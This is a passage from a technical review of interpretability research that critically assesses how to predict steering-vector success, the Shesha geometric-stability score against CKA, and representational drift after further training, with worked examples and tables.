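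A more important limitation is that Hundia and colleagues compared d′ only with the full search. They didn't test a fixed layer or the best of three layers picked at random. Tan and colleagues found that nearly the same layer worked best for most behaviours, so a fixed choice might do almost as well.

Some evidence suggests that the usual fixed choice of layer can fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's final matrix directly to activations from earlier layers to score how well they could already be translated into the right word. Across 24 families of concepts and five models, the peak of this score correlated with how well steering worked (0.86 to 0.91). In a demonstration on two small models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. But as Hundia and colleagues point out, the score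 requires a single known word as the right answer, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have.

### Free text and single outputs

The geometry can also help to judge a single output. Let μ be the midpoint between the class averages. The position of an activation a along the line through them is

κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

which is −1 at the negative average and +1 at the positive one. Hundia and colleagues steered the model, then ran it again without steering on the prompt and the response together, and computed κ. They expected a positive value whenever the response showed the behaviour.

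They scored this test with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with a d′ of about 5 to 10, and −0.07 to 0.30 for the other two, which had a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5. In free text, it varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of computing the vector. *Predictable Steering*, an earlier paper by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, presented the test as a predictor of success on individual examples, and covered only multiple-choice questions and one model.

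The test requires the finished response, so it can detect successful steering but can't predict which inputs will respond to it. On a multiple-choice question, reading the answer also shows whether steering worked.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that a measure of separation did not predict how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text and had GPT-4.1 score the results. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045.

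This is weaker evidence against d′ than it seems. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and neither description includes the spread of the examples. They also compared separation with the final score rather than with the improvement over no steering, so a behaviour the model already showed would count as a success. Their result is still a good reason not to rely on the raw distance between the classes.

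### When the prediction is poor

Low agreement can have several causes, and more data helps only when the sample is too small. Comparing the vectors computed from two halves of the data shows whether it is. If the two vectors are nearly the same but agreement is low, v is an accurate average of differences that point in different directions.

The dataset may then mix several behaviours or formats. Suppose half the differences are (3, 0) and the other half are (0, 3). The average is (1.5, 1.5) and the agreement is 0.71, although it would be 1 within each half. If the halves are instead (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and the agreement is only 0.32, because the larger components, 3 and −3, cancel. Grouping the differences by topic, by answer format or with a clustering method can reveal the mixture, and each group can then have its own vector.

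A probe can work even when d′ along the difference of means is low. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates a case in which the classes overlap along the difference of means but a linear classifier separates them well. The earlier two-coordinate LDA example is similar, with a d′ of 1 along the difference of means and 2.3 along the LDA direction. In such cases the classifier's direction is worth trying, but it needs its own steering test, because in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment the direction that separated the classes best hardly steered the model.

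If none of this helps, prompting or fine-tuning is probably a better choice. A small trial is worthwhile even when the prediction is good. With 100 inputs, a measured anti-steerable share of 30% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a badly unreliable vector.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Agreement can also be low because the model represents a concept along a curve. If the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so the difference of means for "one day later" is zero even though the representation is regular.

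*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* proposes moving along the curve instead. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with points along one of two paths, where t runs from 0 to 1:

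straight path: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved path: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two days, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve. On a perfect circle, the straight path from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from the activations for any day.

On the curved path, the model's answer moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those on ordinary prompts, summed along each path. For days, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across days, months, letters and ages, the curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average.

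They also tested the connection in the other direction, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found for days followed the fitted curve better than a straight path did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. The match for ages was weaker (0.47 against 0.24).

These results are good evidence that the curve matters for the model's output. The practical gain is narrower. Both paths end at the same activation, so following the curve helps with intermediate values but not when someone only wants the answer "Friday". The method also works only for concepts whose values have a known arrangement, and the language-model tests covered only the next word. The researchers leave behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy to future work.

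### Overlapping concepts and individual inputs

Even a vector with high agreement can fail on some inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to overlap between concepts. For each input, they imagine a cylinder around it whose axis is the difference between the input's current activation and one that would lead to a fluent response expressing the concept.

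A steering vector computed from many examples never points exactly along one input's axis. The part of the vector along that axis moves the output towards the concept. The perpendicular part can help or hinder this, depending on whether it contains more of the target concept or more of other concepts. Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular directions as a plane and call the helpful regions of that plane sensitive sectors.

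The axis doesn't determine where these sectors are. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. With more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures give the same difference, and the same steering vector may affect each mixture differently.

Gao and colleagues looked for sectors by optimising steering vectors for a single input and then varying the direction around the resulting axis. Some sides of the axis made the target text more likely and others less likely, and these regions stayed in place as steering became stronger. In a second test, they compared pairs of inputs for each of 100 concepts. Inputs with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034).

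The lack of correlation fits the hypothesis, but noisy estimates of the axes or of the required strengths could also produce it. In a third experiment, Gao and colleagues shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. This result is hard to interpret because shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the vector, and weaker steering would have the same two effects. If the vector's cosine with the axis is 0.3, removing the whole perpendicular part leaves only 30% of its length.

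Gao and colleagues' proof also covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector. Other information about the input may still help, such as which answer the model already gives more probability. Yu and colleagues built a vector from correct answers minus wrong ones and applied it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. Steering favoured whichever answer the model had given more probability beforehand, even when that answer was wrong.

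This could explain some anti-steerable inputs, and anyone can check it before steering by recording the model's preference without steering. The steering result comes from one small model and fixed answer options, so it may not hold for free text. It is still worth reporting results separately for inputs where the model already prefers the intended answer and inputs where it doesn't, because steering is mostly needed for the second group.

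## Measuring how stable a model's geometry is

Directional agreement and d′ describe the examples for one behaviour, so researchers have to recompute them for every new behaviour. A score for the whole model would be more convenient. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju) reports that a model's geometric stability predicts how well it responds to steering, but this claim is based on scores that use task labels. The basic Shesha score uses no labels and measures feature-split stability, which is high if two random halves of a representation's coordinates give similar distances between the same inputs. This score depends on the coordinate system, whereas most probes and steering vectors work equally well in any coordinate system, so it is doubtful that the score can reveal much about them.

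### Computing the score

The input is a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the coordinates at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Using only the coordinates in half A, compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of inputs.
3. Do the same with half B.
4. Rank the distances within each half and compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of ranks.
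5. Repeat this for 30 random splits and average the results.

score = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₃₀) / 30

Suppose there are three inputs and four coordinates, and half A contains the values (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). If half B contains the same values, the two sets of distances are identical and the correlation is +1. If half B instead contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), inputs 2 and 3 have swapped places:

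| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 2, 2 and 0. For m pairs without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1))

With m = 3, this gives 1 − 6 × 8/24 = −1, so the inputs that are closest in one half are furthest apart in the other. In practice, Raju uses up to 1,600 inputs, which give about 1.3 million pairs.

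Multiplying all activations by a constant or reordering the coordinates doesn't change the score. Adding the same vector to every activation does change it, because the cosine depends on where the origin is. A study should therefore state whether it subtracted the average activation before computing the score. In one artificial dataset, subtracting it raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42.

The score is easy to reproduce. Across 15 vision models and two datasets, using different random splits changed it by 0.005 on average, and using 400 inputs instead of 1,600 changed it by 0.012.

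Both halves in this procedure contain the same inputs, so a low score doesn't mean that there were too few inputs. Said and colleagues instead split the examples in half to measure sampling error in a steering vector. Versions of the score for brain recordings split repeated trials, so they measure noise.

### What a high or low score means

A high score means the coordinates are redundant. To illustrate this, Raju generated 200 artificial activations from five hidden factors. Each of the 64 coordinates was a different random mixture of the five factors, plus a little noise. The score was 0.903, because any 32 of the mixtures contain enough information about the five factors to give nearly the same distances. When every coordinate was independent noise, the score was close to zero, because the two halves of the coordinates were unrelated.

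The score measures redundancy rather than usefulness, so a vision model that copied an image's brightness into every coordinate would score high even if it represented nothing else. A low score doesn't show that information is missing, because a single coordinate can hold a feature perfectly.

### Why a rotation changes the score but not CKA

Researchers usually compare representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two representations have similar geometry. For linear CKA, one subtracts the average activation from each representation and computes the dot product between every pair of inputs. If K contains the dot products from the first representation and L those from the second, then

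CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs i and j. CKA is 1 if the two sets of dot products are the same up to a constant factor. A rotation preserves every dot product, so the CKA between a representation and a rotated copy of it is always 1.

The Shesha score has no such guarantee. Raju proves this with an example of four inputs and four coordinates. After a rotation, two coordinates are zero for every input, so one can drop them without losing anything:

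| Input | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| 2 | (2, −1, 2, −1) | (2.83, −1.41) |
| 3 | (−2, 1, −2, 1) | (−2.83, 1.41) |
| 4 | (−2, −1, −2, −1) | (−2.83, −1.41) |

The original coordinates are two copies of the same pair of values, and there are three ways to split them in half. Two of these put one copy of each value in each half, so the distances computed from the two halves have a correlation of 1. The third puts both copies of the first value in one half and both copies of the second in the other, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The score, averaged over the three splits, is 0.5. The rotated version has only two coordinates, so the only possible split separates the two values, and the score is −0.5. The distances between the complete activations are the same in both versions.

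The effect can be much larger. When Raju rotated the 64-coordinate example to align its axes with the principal components, the score fell from 0.903 to −0.008, while CKA stayed at 1.000. The rotation concentrated the five factors in a few coordinates, so each half received different factors.

Researchers often compress activations with principal component analysis before studying them. Compressing to 64 components lowered the average score of the 15 vision models from 0.620 to −0.112. A low score after such compression is therefore weak evidence about the model, and it is better to compute the score on the original coordinates.

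Another difference is that CKA compares two representations, while the Shesha score describes one. In another artificial dataset, Raju deleted the largest principal component. The CKA between the original and altered versions was only 0.27, indicating a large change in geometry. But the Shesha score fell only from 0.981 to 0.955, because the two halves of what remained still agreed with each other. Testing whether an intervention has changed a representation requires a comparison with the original, which the Shesha score doesn't provide.

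Raju also compared the two measures on representations of images, text, proteins and other data, using 2,463 versions in total. The correlation between the measures was 0.75 for transformations such as adding noise or choosing random coordinates, but −0.47 for compression with principal components. An overall correlation would mostly reflect how many versions of each kind the collection contained.

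### Do probes and steering vectors depend on the coordinates?

Let Q be a rotation of activation space. After the rotation, a linear probe with weights Qw gives exactly the same score as one with weights w did before:

(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

Training finds the rotated probe just as easily. The difference of means simply rotates with the data. So do the weights of a logistic regression with the usual penalty on their squared length, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. Steering works the same way:

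Q(h + αv) = Qh + αQv

If the later layers are adjusted to undo the rotation, steering the rotated model with Qv gives the same output as steering the original with v. Two models can therefore have the same probe accuracy and steerability but Shesha scores of 0.9 and zero.

This rules out feature-split stability as the reason ordinary probing or steering works. Stability could still correlate with how well these methods work, because training may tend to produce redundant coordinates in the same models that are easy to steer. Such a correlation would be useful for prediction, but someone would have to measure it, and it might not hold for models trained differently.

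Raju defends the score by arguing that a trained model's coordinates aren't arbitrary, because the model computes in them and interventions act on them. This is a good argument for some layers and methods. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, so rotating these neurons would change what the network computes. Dropout also acts on individual units, as does pruning, which deletes them permanently. A probe can also depend on the coordinates if its penalty favours weights of exactly zero, or if the researcher rescales each coordinate before fitting the probe.

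The argument is much weaker for the residual stream, because later layers mostly multiply its activations by matrices that could be adjusted to cancel a rotation. Most probes of the residual stream use every coordinate, and steering with a difference of means usually changes nearly all of them.

The distinction is clearest when a representation stores a yes-or-no label in just one coordinate, without noise. A probe on all the coordinates is 100% accurate, and one can steer along that coordinate as along any other direction. But a random half of the coordinates includes that one only half the time. A probe trained on the half is 100% accurate if it does and 50% accurate if it doesn't, so its accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If a rotation spreads the label evenly over all the coordinates, the full probe is still 100% accurate, and so is a probe trained on any half.

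One would therefore expect feature-split stability to matter for probes that use only some of the coordinates.

### Stability and transfer in 170 vision models

Raju computed the score for 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families, using six image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain everyday objects, Flowers-102 and Oxford Pets contain similar-looking species and breeds, DTD contains textures, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. Raju measured task alignment, meaning how well each model's features suited a dataset, with LogME, a quick estimate of how well a linear model could predict the labels from the features. Researchers use LogME to choose which pretrained model to transfer to a new task.

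One family, DINOv2, transferred well but had low stability. Its models learn from images without labels. The table compares them with their successor, DINOv3, and ranks are out of 36 families, with 1 the best.

| Dataset | DINOv2 LogME rank | DINOv2 Shesha score (rank) | DINOv3 LogME rank | DINOv3 Shesha score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.369 (36) | 9 | 0.688 (19) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0.266 (35) | 9 | 0.583 (28) |
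| Flowers-102 | 1 | 0.320 (36) | 9 | 0.765 (27) |
| DTD | 13 | 0.472 (29) | 15 | 0.598 (17) |
| Oxford Pets | 12 | 0.535 (33) | 33 | 0.774 (9) |
| EuroSAT | 6 | 0.950 (4) | 4 | 0.922 (8) |

DINOv2 is in the bottom quarter for stability on every dataset except EuroSAT. Features with a low stability score can still work well in a linear model, as the rotation argument predicts.

Good transfer doesn't require low stability either. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, did well on both transfer and stability, and the two measures were not significantly related across families. Models trained this way had higher average stability than self-supervised models on all six datasets, for example 0.80 against 0.67 on CIFAR-10.

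DINOv3 scores higher than DINOv2 on every dataset except EuroSAT, where both score high. Raju has suggested that the cause is Gram anchoring, a step in DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. But these similarities are dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so Gram anchoring can't directly control how the model arranges information across its coordinates. The two generations also differ in other ways, and no experiment has changed only this step.

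DINOv2's low scores may have a simpler explanation. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a representation effectively uses, from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of its principal components:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none. On CIFAR-10, DINOv2 had the highest participation ratio of all the families, 99 compared with an average of 52. When a representation varies in many dimensions, a random half of the coordinates is less likely to capture all of them, so one would expect the halves to agree less. DINOv2's results fit this pattern:

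| Dataset | Participation ratio | Shesha score |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 16 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-100 | 228 | 0.266 |

Raju has instead attributed the low scores to the way DINOv2 arranges its variance across coordinates, and argued that the score is distinct from effective dimensionality. The two are not the same, since their average rank correlation over the 170 models was only −0.36, but the correlation is in the direction that the simpler explanation predicts. One could test between the explanations by applying many random rotations to each model's features and averaging the resulting scores, because that average would not depend on the original coordinates. If DINOv2 still came last, the arrangement of its variance across coordinates would not be the cause.

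The score also doesn't seem to be a general measure of quality. Raju tested whether stable models lose less task alignment when images are corrupted, for example by noise or blur. After controlling for LogME on the clean images, stability was unrelated to this loss on CIFAR-100 (−0.03), and on CIFAR-10 the more stable models lost slightly more (0.26). Raju also trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different optimizer settings. Accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%, while the score ranged from 0.81 to 0.87.

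### Probes on random halves of the coordinates

To test whether the score predicts how much a probe depends on its coordinates, Raju trained probes on random subsets. For each model and dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fix which images are for training and which are for testing.
2. Choose a random half of the coordinates and rescale each one, using the training images.
3. Train a logistic regression on them and record its test accuracy.
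4. Repeat this for 100 random halves and compute the standard deviation of the accuracy.

Because the images stay the same, this standard deviation reflects only the choice of coordinates. If redundant coordinates make probes more consistent, models with higher Shesha scores should have lower standard deviations, so the correlation should be negative.

Task alignment could distort this comparison, because a model that separates the classes very well may do so with almost any half of its coordinates, whatever its Shesha score. Raju therefore also computed partial correlations, which measure the relationship between the Shesha score and the standard deviation that remains after removing what LogME predicts about both. The last column gives the correlation between LogME and the standard deviation after controlling for the Shesha score.

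| Dataset | Shesha score, raw | Shesha score, controlling for LogME | LogME, controlling for Shesha score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| DTD | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| EuroSAT | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.71 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.38 | +0.09 | −0.83 |

The raw correlation is negative and statistically significant on four datasets, not significant on Oxford Pets, and significantly positive on Flowers-102. After controlling for LogME, it is significantly negative on five datasets, and there is no clear relationship on Flowers-102.

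Task alignment probably explains the reversal on Flowers-102. Model families with higher LogME tended to have lower Shesha scores on this dataset, and models with higher LogME had more consistent probes, so low stability appears to go with consistent probes. Controlling for LogME removes most of this effect but doesn't make the correlation negative. The correlation was negative among the third of models with the least accurate probes and positive in the other two thirds.

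LogME is the better predictor on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, by squared partial correlation, the Shesha score explains about 10% of the variation in ranks that LogME leaves unexplained, while LogME explains about 88% of what the Shesha score leaves unexplained. Someone who has labels for the task would learn more from LogME, and could also train a few probes on different halves of the data.

The choice of control affects the result too. When Raju controlled for the probes' average accuracy instead of LogME, the correlation was negative on all six datasets but significant on only four. None of these controls includes the number of coordinates, which differs between models. Half of a wide representation may contain more redundant information than half of a narrow one, which could affect both the Shesha score and the consistency of the probes. Many of the 170 models are closely related, so they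 provide less evidence than 170 independent models would.

Despite these reservations, the results are reasonable evidence that the score is related to how much probes on partial representations vary. This relationship is somewhat expected, because the score and the test both compare random halves of the same coordinates. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary probes, which use all the coordinates and so don't have this source of variation.

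### What changed between versions of the paper

An earlier version of Raju's paper drew much broader conclusions from less evidence. It tested probes only on CIFAR-10, with 20 random halves per model, and found a correlation of −0.30, or −0.38 after controlling for average accuracy. From this, it concluded that geometric stability predicts how sensitive probes are to the choice of coordinates.

It then extended the conclusion to activation patching and steering "by the same mechanism", reasoning that both methods act on structure in particular coordinate directions, but acknowledged that it had tested neither. It advised checking the score before probing, steering or pruning a model, and described a high score as positive evidence that a circuit or direction would generalise.

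The revised version adds the other five datasets, the 100 halves and the control for LogME. CIFAR-10 was a favourable choice, since the same analysis on Flowers-102 would have given the opposite raw correlation. The revision says that the raw relationship depends on the dataset and no longer treats the score as a universal predictor of how robust probes are. It also says that the study doesn't test patching or steering, so its results support no claims about either.

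The earlier advice, now withdrawn, could have led researchers to reject suitable models. DINOv2 would have failed the check on five of the six datasets, although its features are among the easiest for a linear model to use on three of them. To justify the advice for steering, researchers would have to steer many models with vectors of comparable length and show that the score predicts the results better than task alignment does. They could then repeat the analysis after random rotations to test whether the original coordinates contribute to the prediction.

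## Choosing a model by its geometry

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju claims that a score computed from labelled examples predicts which models can be steered. The score's rank correlation with steerability was 0.89 to 0.97, where steerability meant the accuracy a probe lost when Raju shifted a model's vectors along the probe's weights. But the models in this study turn a text into a single vector and don't generate text, so the result is weak evidence about steering a language model. Raju also proposes using geometry to detect changes after further training, but the size of such a change doesn't show whether an old probe still works.

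### Task-aligned stability

Task-aligned stability is a group of four scores that use labels. All the correlations above are for one of them, which we can call label alignment. It is the rank correlation between two lists. The first contains the cosine distance between every pair of inputs, computed using all the coordinates. The second contains 0 for each pair with the same label and 1 for each pair with different labels.

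The score can't reach 1 because the second list has only two values. With two large classes of equal size, the maximum is √3/2, or about 0.87, and reaching it requires every same-label pair to be closer together than every different-label pair.

The other scores are:

- the variance ratio, the share of the total variance that lies between the class averages;
- the class separation ratio, the average distance between inputs from different classes divided by the average distance within classes;
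- LDA stability, the average absolute cosine between the LDA direction from all the data and the directions from random subsamples.

The variance ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio in another form. For two classes of equal size,

variance ratio = SNR / (SNR + 2)

so both rank models in the same order.

Only LDA stability tests whether a result recurs when the data change. Label alignment uses the complete data once, so it measures how well the classes separate, despite its name. Rotating the activations changes none of the four scores, which makes them more plausible predictors of steering than feature-split stability. The Shesha software package uses a different default distance for label alignment and samples at most 300 inputs, so its scores may differ from the paper's.

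### The steering experiment

Raju used three tasks. The first was to classify artificial sentences as positive or negative, and the second, SST-2, was to do the same for sentences from film reviews. In the third, MNLI, the label says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first task covered 69 sentence-embedding models and the other two covered 35 each. For each model, the procedure was as follows:

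1. Split the examples into sets A and B, and compute the geometric scores on A.
2. Train a logistic regression probe on half of B.
3. Add αŵ to the embeddings in the other half, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one and α runs from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
4. Record the largest drop in the probe's accuracy.

A probe with three classes has several weight vectors, so for MNLI Raju used the main direction along which they vary. He averaged the results over 15 random splits. The table shows the rank correlation of each score with the drop in accuracy.

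| Score | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alignment | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Feature-split stability | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |

The Fisher discriminant compares the distance between class averages with the spread within classes. The silhouette score compares each input's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. Procrustes alignment measures how closely two sets of points match after the best rotation. Label alignment is only slightly better than the Fisher discriminant on two of the tasks, and it is worse than Procrustes alignment on SST-2.

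Feature-split stability, the label-free score, fails on both real tasks. (For MNLI, the paper's text gives 0.35 instead of 0.221, but neither is statistically significant.) Raju attributes its success on the artificial sentences to the fact that they vary mainly in sentiment, so a regular geometry is automatically regular with respect to the labels. This is plausible, and the correlation falls to 0.05 after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score. The sample of 1,000 artificial sentences also contained only 512 different ones, so many of them probably appeared in both A and B.

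The vision models show that the label-free score could mislead someone choosing a model. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports that on the five datasets where DINOv2 was in the bottom quarter for feature-split stability, it ranked among the top five of the 36 families for the consistency of its probes on random halves of the coordinates.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

Shifting an embedding by αŵ changes the probe's score by α‖w‖, whatever the embedding contains. A large enough shift puts every point on the same side of the boundary. The probe then gives the same answer every time, and with two balanced classes its accuracy is 50%. The drop is therefore

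drop = original accuracy − 0.5

A model whose probe was 90% accurate gets a steerability of 0.40, and one whose probe was 80% accurate gets 0.30. "Steerability" in this case is probe accuracy minus 0.5, so it's unsurprising that a measure of class separation predicts it.

Whether this happened depends on the lengths of the embeddings. If they all have length one, their positions along ŵ lie between −1 and 1, so a shift of 2 carries every point to the boundary or past it. If they are longer, the effect of the shift depends on their scale. Suppose the class averages lie at −1 and 1 along ŵ and the probe is 90% accurate. A shift of 2 lowers the accuracy to 55%. If another model's embeddings are the same but ten times as long, the same shift lowers the accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two models have identical cosine distances and the same accuracy without steering.

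Raju reports scaling embeddings to length one for the experiments on further training, but does not mention doing so for steering. The embedding norms would show which problem applies to each model.

The control with random directions suggests that many shifts were larger than necessary. In 384 to 768 dimensions, a random unit vector moves a point along the probe's direction ŵ only about 3 to 4% as far as ŵ itself does. If the drop in accuracy were proportional to this movement, ŵ would have 25 to 35 times the effect of a random direction. It had 10.8 times the effect on the artificial sentences, 2.7 times on SST-2 and 1.3 times on MNLI. The simplest explanation is that a small fraction of the largest shift already caused much of the drop in accuracy.

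On MNLI, noise may also have contributed, because taking the largest drop over several strengths gives a positive result even for a direction with no real effect. MNLI also had little class structure to disrupt, as its average label alignment was 0.02, compared with 0.23 on SST-2 and 0.60 on the artificial sentences.

Raju reports that models trained for document retrieval often classify well but are hard to steer, which is evidence against reducing the result to probe accuracy. However, the paper doesn't give these models' accuracies or test probe accuracy as a predictor. Correlating the drop with the original accuracy would be an easy check.

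Raju also found that label alignment still correlated with the drop (0.62 to 0.76) after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score. He concludes that steering depends on how reliable the class structure is under perturbation, as well as on how well the classes separate. But computing label alignment involves no perturbation. It is a third measure of separation, and it may simply track probe accuracy more closely than the other two.

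Even if the correlation reflects more than probe accuracy, extending it to language models is a large step. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layers respond to the shift. In a language model, a shift along a direction can change a probe's score without changing the text. Raju acknowledges that the study doesn't cover the hidden states of models that generate text.

### How much generating models differ

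A score for choosing models is useful only if some models are easier to steer than others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three methods on up to 36 language models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten examples. Adding it to the activations on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. A task vector is the whole state at one layer from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the state on a prompt without examples.

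The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which the resulting accuracy was at least a given fraction of the accuracy from five worked examples.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers searched all layers and kept the best result, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. For function vectors with the best settings, they also searched 64 combinations of strength and number of heads, using only 50 test items per task.

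The third method, DoLa, adjusts the model's output probabilities by comparing the final layer with an earlier one, without changing activations. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.41 to 0.52 and left Mistral 7B at 0.48, but it lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46.

Which models did well also depended on the method. Instruction tuning and similar training improved the average result for function vectors but worsened it for task vectors. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors, while results for function vectors showed almost no pattern across models, so a single score per model can't predict how well both methods will work. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural property, such as the number of layers or attention heads, that explained the differences,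 and they didn't test whether geometry does.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the ranking of 40 behaviours was similar in Llama and Qwen. But a similar ranking doesn't rule out that one model is harder to steer overall, and two models are too few to estimate how much models vary. The two studies are compatible if one separates the contributions:

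steerability = overall average + model effect + task effect + interaction

The interaction between model and task is large if different models suit different tasks. Sakata and colleagues' directions, for example, controlled Llama much better than Qwen for organisms but only slightly better for organizations.

There is good evidence that how well steering works depends heavily on the task, and Da Silva and colleagues show that the choice of model can matter too. If much of the difference between models varies by task, a useful score has to be computed separately for each task. Task-aligned scores are computed this way, so a result for sentiment is not enough to conclude that a model is steerable in general.

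### Detecting change after further training

Raju's second proposal is to monitor a model's geometry as it undergoes further training. He compared 23 pairs of language models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on 200 short prompts. For each pair, he computed

drift = 1 − rank correlation between the two sets of cosine distances

The average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% when he used 1 − CKA. He concludes that his measure is nearly twice as sensitive.

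The two percentages aren't comparable, though, because they come from different scales. Doubling every CKA value would make CKA look twice as sensitive, but it wouldn't detect anything new. The same problem affects a test in which Raju added noise to 26 embedding models and set the alarm threshold at 5% for both measures. His measure reached the threshold first in 19 models and CKA in none. But at the noise level where his measure averaged 5.4%, CKA averaged 3.9%, so a lower threshold for CKA would have removed most of the advantage.

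Comparisons that don't depend on scale show almost no difference between Raju's measure, CKA and Procrustes distance. In the 26 models, their rank correlations with lost accuracy were 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935, respectively. In a test of detecting small weight changes, their AUROCs were 0.990, 0.987 and 0.988. At a fixed threshold, Raju's measure and CKA both had false alarm rates of about 7%, against 44% for Procrustes distance.

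The drift measure is probably more sensitive than CKA because CKA subtracts the average activation and the drift measure doesn't, so only the drift measure responds when training adds the same vector to every activation. Raju attributes the extra sensitivity to the fact that a rotation can change the Shesha score, but that can't be the reason. As Shesha's *Drift Metrics* guide explains, drift compares the distances from two complete representations. It doesn't split the coordinates, so a rotation has no effect on it.

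Some of the drift may come from the chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, rather than from training. Raju applied a template whenever a model's tokenizer included one. If only the instruction-tuned model had one, the two models processed different text.

Pythia-1B and its "deduped" counterpart, one of the 23 pairs, were pretrained separately on two versions of the same data, so neither is a further-trained version of the other. Their drift was 10.6%, the second lowest. Two separately trained models can therefore have low drift, even though one would not expect a probe to transfer reliably between them.

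### Whether an old probe needs refitting

Drift and probe failure can occur independently. Suppose further training rotates all the activations by 90° in a plane that contains the probe's direction. Every distance between activations stays the same, so the drift is zero, but the old probe now measures a different feature. Training could also rearrange the activations in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which could produce a large drift without changing any probe score.

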